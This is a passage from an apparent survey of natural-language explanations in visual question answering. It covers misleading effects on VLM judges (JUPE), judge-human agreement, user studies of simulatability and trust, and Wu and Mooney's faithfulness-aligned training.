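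Their complaints about the scores are more useful for judging the method. Some found the listed facts vague or irrelevant, and one suggested weighting them by importance. Another pointed out that a good explanation may need common-sense knowledge that isn't visible in the image. Five participants found cases where masking had removed nearly everything that Contrastiveness could use. In one, a VLM called a black shirt white, and masking the colours left little in the explanation that could favour one colour over another. The explanation scored 0.001. It was wrong and deserved a low score, but a correct explanation of a colour could easily lose its evidence in the same way.

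### Plausible explanations mislead judges

A plausible explanation can mislead a model judge, much as it can mislead a person. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JUPE, a benchmark that measures this effect. The judge sees an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers add or change an explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same, so any change in the rating must come from the explanation, apart from some random variation.

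The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini supplied the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right, and wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words. There were also two control conditions. Vacuous explanations were generic text about "key visual elements" that would fit any question, and mismatched explanations belonged to another question of the same type. These are the average results for 14 judges, counting both "incorrect" verdicts as rejections:

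| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain, written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 points less often when the answers came with a plain explanation. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it still accepted the answer over a third of the time after a plausible explanation was added. Explanations rewritten to be persuasive had about the same average effect as plain ones.

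The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so they might have become better informed or just more lenient. Cai and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. Let W be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, R the share of right answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

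d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Discriminability, d′, is higher when a judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (He and colleagues use the same name for a different measure.) The criterion, c, is lower when the judge is more willing to accept any answer. Based on the average rates in the table, adding a plain explanation raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84.

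Cai and colleagues calculated the changes in c and d′ for each judge and averaged them. With plain explanations, c fell by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), so the judges had clearly become more willing to accept answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change. d′ rose by 0.04, with an interval of −0.16 to +0.26, which allows for a modest improvement or a modest loss. This shift is hard to see in average accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the extra right answers the judges accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

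Judges became more lenient only when an explanation supported the particular answer. Extra text alone doesn't cause the leniency, because in the controls, vacuous explanations made judges slightly stricter and mismatched ones made all 14 much stricter.

Two judges were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when given plain explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini's criterion shifted about as little with vacuous text as with real explanations, so the content seems to have had little influence on it. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but explanations misled it, like the other judges, on a separate set of questions about locating objects. Rejection of wrong answers fell most in the open models, by 20 points on average. InternVL3.5-8B's rate fell from 41.7% to 10.4%.

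The results may not carry over to the best judges now available, because Cai and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026 and set each proprietary model's reasoning to its lowest level. But explanations also raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges had to reason before giving a verdict. In tests with the persuasive explanations, the researchers told ten judges either to be conservative or to work out their own answer first. Both instructions raised the average rejection rate for wrong answers, but not for every judge. The instruction to be conservative raised it by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

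JUPE's judges assessed only answers, but a judge that becomes lenient about an answer may well become lenient about its explanation too. Visual Fidelity, from He and colleagues, has some protection against this because its verifier sees one question at a time and never reads the explanation. Nobody appears to have tested whether this design makes the verifier harder to mislead.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that VLM judges also often choose the more informative of two answers, even when they can detect that it conflicts with the image. They reduced this bias by up to 17% by having the judge first correct whatever contradicts the image, then compare both answers with the corrected version. If judges treat explanations the same way, a VLM's paragraph will tend to score higher than a VQA-X annotator's nine words, whether or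 not the extra details are true.

### Agreement between model judges and people

How well model judges agree with people generally depends a lot on what they have to decide. *XAI-Arena* (2026) cites earlier studies that found moderate to strong correlations between model judges and people on many kinds of text, but warns that results vary with the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) concluded from an experiment on explanations of how a model classified iris flowers that model judges were not yet ready to replace people. *MJ1* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in 2025, were 70–76% accurate on a broader test of choosing between responses that involve images.

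*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of AI and human ratings for explanations of images, though its task was image classification, not VQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini rated explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, and three researchers rated 192 of the same explanations, with two of them scoring each one. The table compares some of these results with others and matches each score to one of the five criteria. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and ρ is the Spearman correlation. Both have a maximum of 1, but they are not interchangeable.

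| Score | Closest criterion | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues: Visual Fidelity | Visual fidelity | κ = 0.51 and 0.49 (two experts) |
| He and colleagues: Contrastiveness | Plausibility | κ = 0.44 and 0.39 (two experts) |
| Hossain and colleagues: Concept Attribution | Plausibility, but only whether evidence is missing | Not measured |
| Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues: comprehensibility | Comprehensibility | ρ = 0.73 |
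| Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues: features that separate the classes | Plausibility | ρ = 0.66 |
| Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues: freedom from hallucination | Visual fidelity | ρ = 0.38 |

The encouraging correlation for comprehensibility may be weak evidence of how well the judge scores ordinary explanations. The judge gave explanations in formal logic notation an average of 3.97 for comprehensibility, while the three more readable formats all averaged above 4.9. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the judge and the researchers both scoring logic notation lower than English, and the judge might be much worse at ranking two clear sentences.

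The low correlation for hallucination has a similar complication because, as Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues point out, most explanations scored near 5, which left little variation to correlate. The judge also hadn't seen the example images that the classifier saw, so it couldn't check comparisons with them. But two different judge models also agreed poorly with each other on hallucination, with correlations of about 0.3. Judges can do much better when the question is simple and the details are well defined. For *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, GPT-5.2 decided whether 1,045 descriptions correctly identified what a puzzle showed. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86.

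He and colleagues' Visual Fidelity falls between these results, although its individual steps were quite reliable. Three experts judged that 95.2% of the generated questions were properly based on the explanation and image, and that 95.0% of the verifier's answers were right. The moderate kappa is partly explained by how the researchers set up the comparison. They told the two experts to fail an explanation if any visual detail was wrong, but counted a Visual Fidelity of 0.5 or more as a pass. The explanation about noon would therefore pass by its score but fail by the experts' instructions. The experts also fell far short of perfect agreement with each other, with kappas of 0.68 for Visual Fidelity and 0.46 for Contrastiveness.

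Some researchers also use model judges to score what they call faithfulness. For *SpatialChain* (2026), a spatial reasoning benchmark, a judge and human annotators rated the "reasoning faithfulness" of chains of thought. The agreement score was 0.488 between the judge and an individual annotator, and 0.443 between two annotators. *SpatialChain* treats human agreement as the ceiling for any rater and concludes that the judge has reached it. An agreement of 0.443 could equally mean that the annotators had no reliable way to tell whether a chain of thought was faithful, as one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about human judgements of faithfulness.

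People and AI judges agree more on the narrower question of whether a model's final answer is consistent with its written reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports high agreement on this in a small study. Finding inconsistencies is useful because reasoning that supports one answer can't fully explain a different one, but consistency doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer.

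None of these scores measures human-like style. The scores from He and colleagues and from Hossain and colleagues don't measure faithfulness either, because they depend only on the image, question, options, answer and explanation.

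## Testing what people learn from explanations

People can rate an explanation as clear and convincing without learning anything about the system from it. To find out what they learn, researchers ask them to predict the system's answers, notice its mistakes or work with it. People should get better at these tasks after reading an explanation if it is comprehensible and contains information about the system.

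Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour. Researchers usually measure it as

gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

The gain can be negative. Someone who has read the shortcut system's sentence about the surfboard would probably predict, wrongly, that the system won't answer "surfing" for a swimmer in heavy surf. Someone who had read no explanation might predict its answer better.

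### Predicting answers and mistakes

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had 280 crowdworkers predict the behaviour of a VQA system from 2016. Each worker got a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. The first 50 images were for practice and the last 50 were the test. During practice, some workers learned after each prediction whether the system had been right or what it had answered.

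| Workers predicted | Simple strategy | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the system was right | 58.29% (always guess "right") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| The exact answer | 31.43% (always guess its usual answer to that question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

People learned some patterns in the system's answers from fifty examples. The system usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed, and answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. In the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with random images, so a question about the colour of an umbrella often came with a picture that had no umbrella. Common sense is little help in guessing the system's answer to such a question.

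Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added explanations. Some workers saw a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. Others saw attention maps, which show how much weight the system gave to parts of the image and words of the question, or heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates which image regions contributed to an answer. None of these significantly changed how well workers did on either task, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

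Part of the reason may be that the bar charts contained little to learn from. A small neural network that predicted failures from the top five confidence values was right 61% of the time, barely better than always guessing "right". With the values for all 1,000 answers, it reached 81%. The heatmaps are harder to dismiss, because a network that received them along with the question reached 73%. They evidently contained some useful information, but people may not have been able to extract it. (The networks also learned from far more than 50 examples.)

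Unlike the explanations above, those that Park and colleagues tested were sentences, and the result was more encouraging. Participants saw an image, a question, the correct answer and PJ-X's explanation, but not PJ-X's answer, and guessed whether PJ-X had answered correctly. PJ-X had answered half of the items correctly. The researchers ran the test on VQA-X and on their dataset about what people in photographs are doing.

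| Explanation | Accuracy, VQA-X | Accuracy, activities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| From the version without an attention map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| From the version trained on image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| From the full PJ-X, with sentence and map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because Park and colleagues' explanations could reveal the hidden answer. If the correct answer is "surfing" and the explanation mentions a sail, a participant can work out that the system probably answered "windsurfing" and was therefore wrong. This works as long as the explanation matches the system's answer, even if it doesn't describe how the system reached it. PJ-X's generator can write a matching sentence for any answer it receives. Even the version trained on plain descriptions achieved 9 of the 12.5 points gained on VQA-X.

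A real user has the opposite problem of knowing the system's answer but not whether it is correct. The rise from 57.5% to 70.0% is good evidence that people understood the explanations well enough to compare them with an answer, but weak evidence that they would help someone who didn't already know the correct answer or who wanted to predict the system's behaviour on a new photograph.

### Working with a VQA system

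*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned VQA into a guessing game. The system picks a secret image from a set of similar ones, and the player tries to identify it by asking the system questions. Some of the system's answers are wrong, so the player has to decide which to trust.

In the main experiment, 69 crowdworkers played 1,469 games with five images each. Most alternated between sessions with and without explanations, while a control group never saw any. One group saw heatmaps, one saw the system's answers to five related questions, and one saw both. The game displayed these explanations for all five images, so players could check which image's explanation best fitted the answer they received.

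| Explanation | Games won with it | Games the same group won without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmaps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Answers to related questions | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |

Ray and colleagues report larger gains, of 8.1 points overall and 10.3 for related questions, because their baseline is the first session of all workers, including the control group. Compared with the same groups' sessions without explanations, the gains were 5.0 and 6.9 points. Heatmaps alone had no significant effect, which agrees with Chandrasekaran and colleagues' result.

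The most useful explanations in the game were the system's answers to related questions. These are further examples of what the system does rather than reasons for its answer, much like the feedback in the earlier study. If the system answers that there is a skateboarder in the picture but its answers to related questions don't fit, a player has reason to doubt it. In both experiments, people learned more from seeing additional answers than from seeing which parts of the picture the system attended to.

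Other workers rated whether the explanations for the secret image were correct. Players won less often with incorrect explanations than with none, perhaps because a bad explanation made them doubt a good answer. Correct explanations generally did not raise the win rate. But in games where most of the system's answers were wrong, players who had seen at least one reasonably correct explanation won significantly more often than players without explanations (p = 0.013).

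In one game, for example, the system's answer pointed to an image with a prominent toilet, but the explanations suggested that it had also detected a toilet in another image, probably by mistaking a bathtub or sink for one. The player asked whether there was a sink and then found the secret image. An explanation that exposes a mistake like this gives the player the information they need, even though it justifies the answer poorly and raters might well score it badly for plausibility.

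Players also liked having explanations. In an earlier competition, about 60 people played in six teams and lost extra points for using explanations. They still used them in 61% of games in the first half and 91% in the second. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others, although players who gave up points for explanations may also have been playing more carefully.

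### Noticing what a system cannot do

*The Illusion of Competence* provides the most direct test of whether sentence explanations reveal a VQA system's limitations. Sieker and colleagues (2024) removed the colour from some of the images they gave to VQA systems. Participants saw the original colour images and did not know about the change. If the explanations were informative, participants should have noticed that the system had trouble with colour.

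The study had 160 participants, all native English speakers with normal colour vision. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw their explanations. NLX-GPT and PJ-X answered questions about photographs from VQA-X, while NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX answered questions about the coloured blocks of CLEVR-X. The researchers chose 128 items, half with colour input and half with greyscale. They used only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so they could attribute the mistakes to the missing colour.

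Participants rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene and was competent overall. Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to leave the colour rating unchanged or lower it. These are NLX-GPT's average ratings when it received greyscale images:

| Ability | VQA-X, answer only | VQA-X, with explanation | CLEVR-X, answer only | CLEVR-X, with explanation |
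| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises colours | 1.73 | 2.36 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.08 | 2.95 |
| Recognises materials | 1.71 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 2.62 |
| Understands the scene | 1.87 | 2.29 | 1.97 | 2.61 |
| Is competent overall | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 2.13 |

Explanations raised the ratings of every ability, including colour recognition, and did so for PJ-X and Uni-NLX too. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since an explanation that correctly mentions a cylinder is evidence that the system can recognise shapes, even if its answer is wrong. But the higher ratings for colour recognition are unjustified, because the system never received the colours.

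The explanations misled people because they used colour words fluently. When asked what season a photograph showed, NLX-GPT answered "fall" from the greyscale version, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could not see green, but trees usually are green, and the annotators whose sentences it learned from would often have said so. On CLEVR-X, it could take colours from the question. When a question asked about large yellow shiny objects, the explanation for the greyscale image mentioned "a large yellow shiny cylinder". Of the 64 CLEVR-X questions in the study, 59 contained a colour term. An explanation that described the shades of grey in the input would have sounded odd, but it would have revealed that the model could not see colour.

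Ratings of the greyscale systems stayed low even with explanations. Participants marked the wrong answers as incorrect in about 90% of judgements with explanations and 88% without. Those shown explanations also noticed that the explanations didn't fit the images, giving them a median of 1 out of 5 for consistency with the image but 4 for fluency. They still thought more highly of the system than participants who saw only its wrong answers.

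Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of its actual performance, but their results for colour images don't really support "regardless". When the systems had colour and answered correctly, explanations raised competence ratings slightly on CLEVR-X but lowered them on VQA-X, from 4.66 to 4.38 for NLX-GPT and from 4.50 to 3.71 for PJ-X. A better description is that explanations made working and defective systems look more alike. The difference in competence ratings between colour and greyscale shrank for every system, from 2.90 points to 1.83 for PJ-X but by only 0.02 for Uni-NLX.

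One result suggests that explanations helped. On CLEVR-X, participants rated NLX-GPT's colour recognition further below its other abilities when they saw explanations. The difference between its shape and colour ratings grew from 0.39 to 1.02, whereas for photographs it shrank from 0.50 to 0.34. CLEVR-X explanations are supposed to mention every relevant property, which may have made colour errors easier to find.

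BERTScore barely changed when the images lost their colour. NLX-GPT's explanations on VQA-X scored 0.72 with both colour and greyscale images, while people's average rating for consistency with the image fell from 4.53 to 1.85. The other scores changed by at most 0.02. A sentence about green trees resembles what an annotator would write, whether or not the system had access to the colour.

The design made it hard for participants to learn about any one system. Each person judged 32 items that mixed systems, datasets and colour conditions, whereas Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers saw 50 answers from the same system. The greyscale experiment therefore measures people's impressions from single examples, and a user who spent weeks with one system might eventually notice that it was colour-blind. The systems are also much weaker than current VLMs, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to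 have repeated the experiment with a current one.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of people using explanations mostly concern text. In VQA, He and colleagues found that people judged a VLM's answers more accurately when its explanations came with quality scores.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation, in a system that answers questions about scanned pages. The system highlights the parts of the page relevant to the question, draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and then reads the answer from inside the box alone. Seventeen participants judged 204 examples and correctly identified 88% of the system's correct answers and 91% of its incorrect ones.

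Participants also tried to answer questions using only the highlighted regions. They found the right answer 88% of the time when the system had been right, but only 15% of the time when it had been wrong. This is useful because people can see that a box is in the wrong place, while a written explanation can sound equally good whether the system is right or wrong. However, the study had no comparison group without explanations and didn't test written ones, so it doesn't show that the same people would have done worse with a written reason. The design also lowers accuracy, and the system answered only 34% of questions correctly on one standard dataset.

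In a text-only study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

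Confidence rose with almost no rise in accuracy, which is clearly unearned trust, although some of the added confidence could come from looking at the same question twice. The results support only a very small benefit, at least for people, but Hong and Roth describe them as evidence that explanations help people understand model behaviour.

According to the participants' comments, explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One participant read about a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a memorable detail that didn't settle the new question. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant assumed that GPT-4 would call police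 work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe this explanation as persuasive but not diagnostic.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with factual questions, also in text. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Sources, which give readers something to check beyond the model's own claims, increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

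### Using AI models in place of participants

Some researchers have an AI model make the predictions instead of people. *WeNLEX* (2026), a paper on explaining diagnoses from chest X-rays, uses the medical vision-language model CheXagent for this. CheXagent receives an explanation, with or without the X-ray, and tries to reproduce the original system's prediction. Its performance with the X-ray alone is a baseline.

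*WeNLEX* also describes an earlier test from the work on NLX-GPT, in which a language model receives a VQA question and an explanation and tries to answer the question. For the question "What sport is pictured?", the explanation "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard" would easily pass because it almost contains the answer. It would pass even if the VQA system had relied on a shortcut.

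Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined problems of this kind in text classification. They had language models predict a classifier's outputs on a set of examples, half of which it had classified wrongly. A model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Models given only a description of the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually improved the scores only slightly.

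Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" means the predictor has to learn from the explanations what each label means, but Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak the hidden names. A dummy explanation that just named the predicted class beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The predictors were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering. Stronger ones might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

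AI predictors can also greatly overstate how much people learn. In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people, though the AI averages cover a larger set of questions. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time.

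Even a real gain in prediction may not come from information about the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini a chain of thought from one model and had it predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage of text. Chains of thought from Llama 3 raised GPT-5-mini's rate of exact matches by 24.0 points, but they also improved its predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit evidently came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers. Only the rest could reflect something particular to Llama 3, so simulatability is at best indirect evidence of faithfulness.

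### When human-like wording helps

In the same study, Hong and Roth tested whether fluent wording makes an explanation more informative. They first used an attribution method to identify the sentence in the passage that most influenced a model's answer. One version of the explanation put that sentence into a fixed template beginning "The model mainly relies on". In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as a concise, natural sentence.

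| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, across three models |
| --- | --- |
| Template containing the influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Model's own post hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 points |

The stiff template was far more useful than the fluent rewriting, which shows that making an explanation read more naturally can fail to make it more informative. This doesn't mean that fluency is harmful, since a concise rewriting can easily lose details. The predictor was also an AI model that has no difficulty with awkward English, and people might find the template harder to use.

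Persuasive style may not matter much for trust either. Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques in explanations shown to AI judges, and the most rhetorical ones were no better at getting wrong answers accepted. The colour words that misled participants in Sieker and colleagues' study weren't rhetorical.

Human-like wording is therefore most likely to help when it makes a real fact about the system easier to understand. "I answered 'surfing' because breaking waves fill most of the picture" is as natural as the sentence about the surfboard, and for the system with the shortcut, it would also let a user predict the mistake about the swimmer. Human-like wording produces unearned trust when the details come from what people usually say about such a picture, because users take a mention of green trees as a sign that the system detected green.

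It also matters whether users can check the details. In the greyscale experiment, people could see the photographs and rejected most of the wrong answers. Blind and low-vision users often can't check an answer against the photograph. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which they were more likely than sighted evaluators to find a model's fluent but incorrect responses plausible. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed themselves for low-stakes errors, for example because of how they had pointed the camera or lit the scene. Users who blame themselves for a wrong answer have no reason to trust the system less next time.

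## Training systems to be faithful and human-like

A system that learns to explain by imitating people will write like a person, but imitation doesn't teach it to mention what its own answers depended on. Wu and Mooney wanted explanations that read like human ones and also refer to the objects their system had used to find the answer. Nobody can write such explanations for a network to copy, so they took the human explanations in VQA-X and tried to pick out the ones that matched the objects the network had used.

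### How Wu and Mooney's system works

The system has an answering module and an explanation module. A segmentation program first outlines up to 80 objects in the photograph. The answering module weights these objects according to the question and uses them to choose an answer. It answers 80.3% of the VQA-X test questions correctly. Its parameters stay fixed while the explanation module is trained, so this training cannot change the answers.

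The explanation module receives the question, an answer and the weighted objects, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It sets its own weights on the objects for each word, but it receives only a weak signal from objects to which the answering module gave little weight.

To compare what the two modules rely on, Wu and Mooney use Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to an output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Here the parts are the outlined objects, so each object gets one number. For the answer, the output is the answering module's score for "surfing". For an explanation, it is the log-probability that the explanation module assigns to the whole sentence. The second calculation works for any sentence, including one that a person wrote.

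If g_a is the list for the answer and g_e the list for the explanation, the faithfulness score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S_f = (g_a · g_e) / (|g_a| |g_e|)

It is 1 if the answer and the explanation draw on the same objects in the same proportions, and near 0 if they draw on different ones. Here is an example with invented numbers for the surfing photograph, as if it contained only three objects:

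| | Surfer | Wave | Board | S_f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer: "surfing" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Explanation A: "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Explanation B: "Because there are big waves" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

For explanation A, the products of matching numbers add up to 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.98. Dividing this sum by the lengths of the two lists, 1.005 and 0.990, gives a score of about 0.99. For explanation B, the products add up to only 0.255, and the score is about 0.27.

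During training, Wu and Mooney discard human explanations that score below 0.3, which removes explanation B but keeps explanation A. They also discard explanations for questions that the answering module got wrong, because those explanations support a different answer from the module's.

The threshold should start low, because an untrained explanation module produces meaningless scores. The formula in the paper is 0.3 × max(0.02 × it, 1), where "it" is the number of iterations. Ambsdorf was unsure what advantage this has. If an iteration is one training step, the threshold would pass 1, the highest possible cosine, after 167 steps, and the system would then discard everything. The formula makes sense with "min" in place of "max", which would raise the threshold from 0 to 0.3 over the first 50 steps.

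The explanation module then learns from the remaining sentences by minimising

L = L_XE + L_s + L_f, where L_f = 1 − S_f

L_XE is lower when the module assigns a higher probability to the human sentence. L_f, the alignment loss, pushes the module to use the same objects that the answer is based on. L_s trains a component that determines, for each word, whether to rely on the image, as for "surfboard", or on the words so far, as for "the".

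Finally, the system links words to objects. For each common noun it generated mainly from the image, it finds the object that had the highest weight when it wrote the word. If that weight is above 0.2, the word and the object appear in the same colour. On average, 1.6 words per explanation are linked this way.

### Whether the two aims agree

By the last round of training, the system could not trace about 30% of the human explanations to the objects behind the answer. Wu and Mooney suggest that the annotator may have relied on different evidence from the network, or that the explanation module may have failed to connect the sentence with the right objects. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, so the 30% figure does not measure how often people and the network disagree about the evidence.

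Few explanations scored between 0.1 and 0.6, which the paper takes as a sign of a clear boundary between faithful and unfaithful explanations. But the training could have produced that gap, because the alignment loss raises the scores of explanations that pass the filter and the module never learns from the others.

About 15,000 of the 29,459 training explanations remained after filtering. For comparison, the researchers also trained the system on 15,000 randomly chosen explanations and on the full set.

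| Training explanations | S_f | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000, random | 0.38 | 83.4 | 24.1 | 16.2 |
| 15,000, filtered | 0.45 | 85.1 | 24.7 | 16.6 |
| 15,000, filtered, with alignment loss | 0.56 | 86.7 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| All 29,000, unfiltered | Not reported | 88.8 | 24.4 | 17.9 |

Wu and Mooney conclude that explanations that reflect the answering process can match human ones better than direct imitation does. With 15,000 explanations, both kinds of score rose. But the random sample came from the whole training set, where the answering module gets about 17% of questions wrong, and some of the improvement may come from removing those questions.

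Compared with the version trained on the full set, the filtered and aligned version did better on BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, but worse on CIDEr, SPICE and the match with regions that people had marked. The faithfulness training therefore caused little loss of similarity to human explanations, which is a good result for a method that discards half its data. This suggests that the two aims are compatible, but not that pursuing faithfulness makes explanations more human-like, since keeping all the data gave a higher CIDEr score.

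Another problem is that the alignment loss trains the system to raise S_f, so the score can't serve as an independent check of faithfulness. An increase from 0.45 to 0.56 shows that the training worked as intended.

Wu and Mooney did run a second check, using LIME. This attribution method hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. For each question they made 256 variations of the image features, hiding each object with a probability of 0.4. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts the system's output from which objects are visible, using no more than K objects. The weight w_i of object i in this model estimates its influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is

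score = Σ |w_i| max_j cos(v_i, v_j) / Σ |w_i|

where v_i is the list of visual features for object i, and j runs over the objects linked to words in the explanation. Each influential object therefore counts according to its resemblance to the most similar linked object.

With K = 2, the score was 0.601 after training on random explanations, 0.651 after filtering, and 0.705 after filtering and alignment. This score is better evidence than S_f because the training never used LIME. Still, 0.705 is less impressive given that the system reached 0.601 without any faithfulness training.

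The score is also lenient. Suppose the surfer has a weight of 0.6 and the wave 0.4, the explanation links only to the surfer, and the features of the two objects have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, although the explanation missed 40% of the influence. Linking to irrelevant objects isn't penalized either, so an explanation that linked to every object in the picture would score 1.

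Crowdworkers rated explanations of 1,000 correct answers on how well the highlighted regions supported the answer and how well the coloured regions matched the coloured words. On both questions, about 70% of the ratings were positive and about 45% were in the top category. The workers did not rate any other system for comparison, and they were not asked whether the sentence sounded human or gave a good reason. The only evidence of human-like style is therefore the similarity to references. *e-ViL* later collected human ratings of plausibility on VQA-X. Its rebuilt version of the system scored slightly below PJ-X, but lacked the faithfulness training.

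### The same objects, but a different reason

Even a perfect S_f would only mean that the same objects mattered for the answer and for the sentence. For the shortcut system, which relies on the breaking waves, the contributions might be 0.1 for the surfer, 0.95 for the wave and 0.1 for the board. Explanation A, about the man on the surfboard, would then score 0.44 and pass the filter.

The alignment loss could then make the problem worse. The explanation module would still have to reproduce the sentence about the surfboard, but training would also push it to rely on the wave. It could do both, because pictures of breaking waves in the training data often come with sentences about surfboards. S_f would approach 1 even though the sentence still gave the wrong reason.

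Ambsdorf concludes that matching attributions are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The example is two toy models that each receive a pair of numbers and ignore the first. One outputs the second number, and the other outputs −1 if the second number is zero and 1 otherwise. An attribution method would give the same result for both, since only the second number affects the output, yet the models compute different things. Ambsdorf still conjectures that a consistent match across a large set of difficult questions would be good grounds for calling a system faithful.

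Ambsdorf's own experiments give some reason for caution about that. They used a modified S_f that covers the words of the question as well as the image. It replaces Grad-CAM with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be flat even for a feature that matters. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a cosine of zero. Ambsdorf then trained versions of e-UG, the *e-ViL* team's system, whose explanation generators received different inputs:

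| Input to the explanation generator | Score for question words, VQA-X | Score for hypothesis words, e-SNLI-VE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering model's features, question and answer | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Answering model's features only | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Question and answer only | 0.60 | 0.45 |

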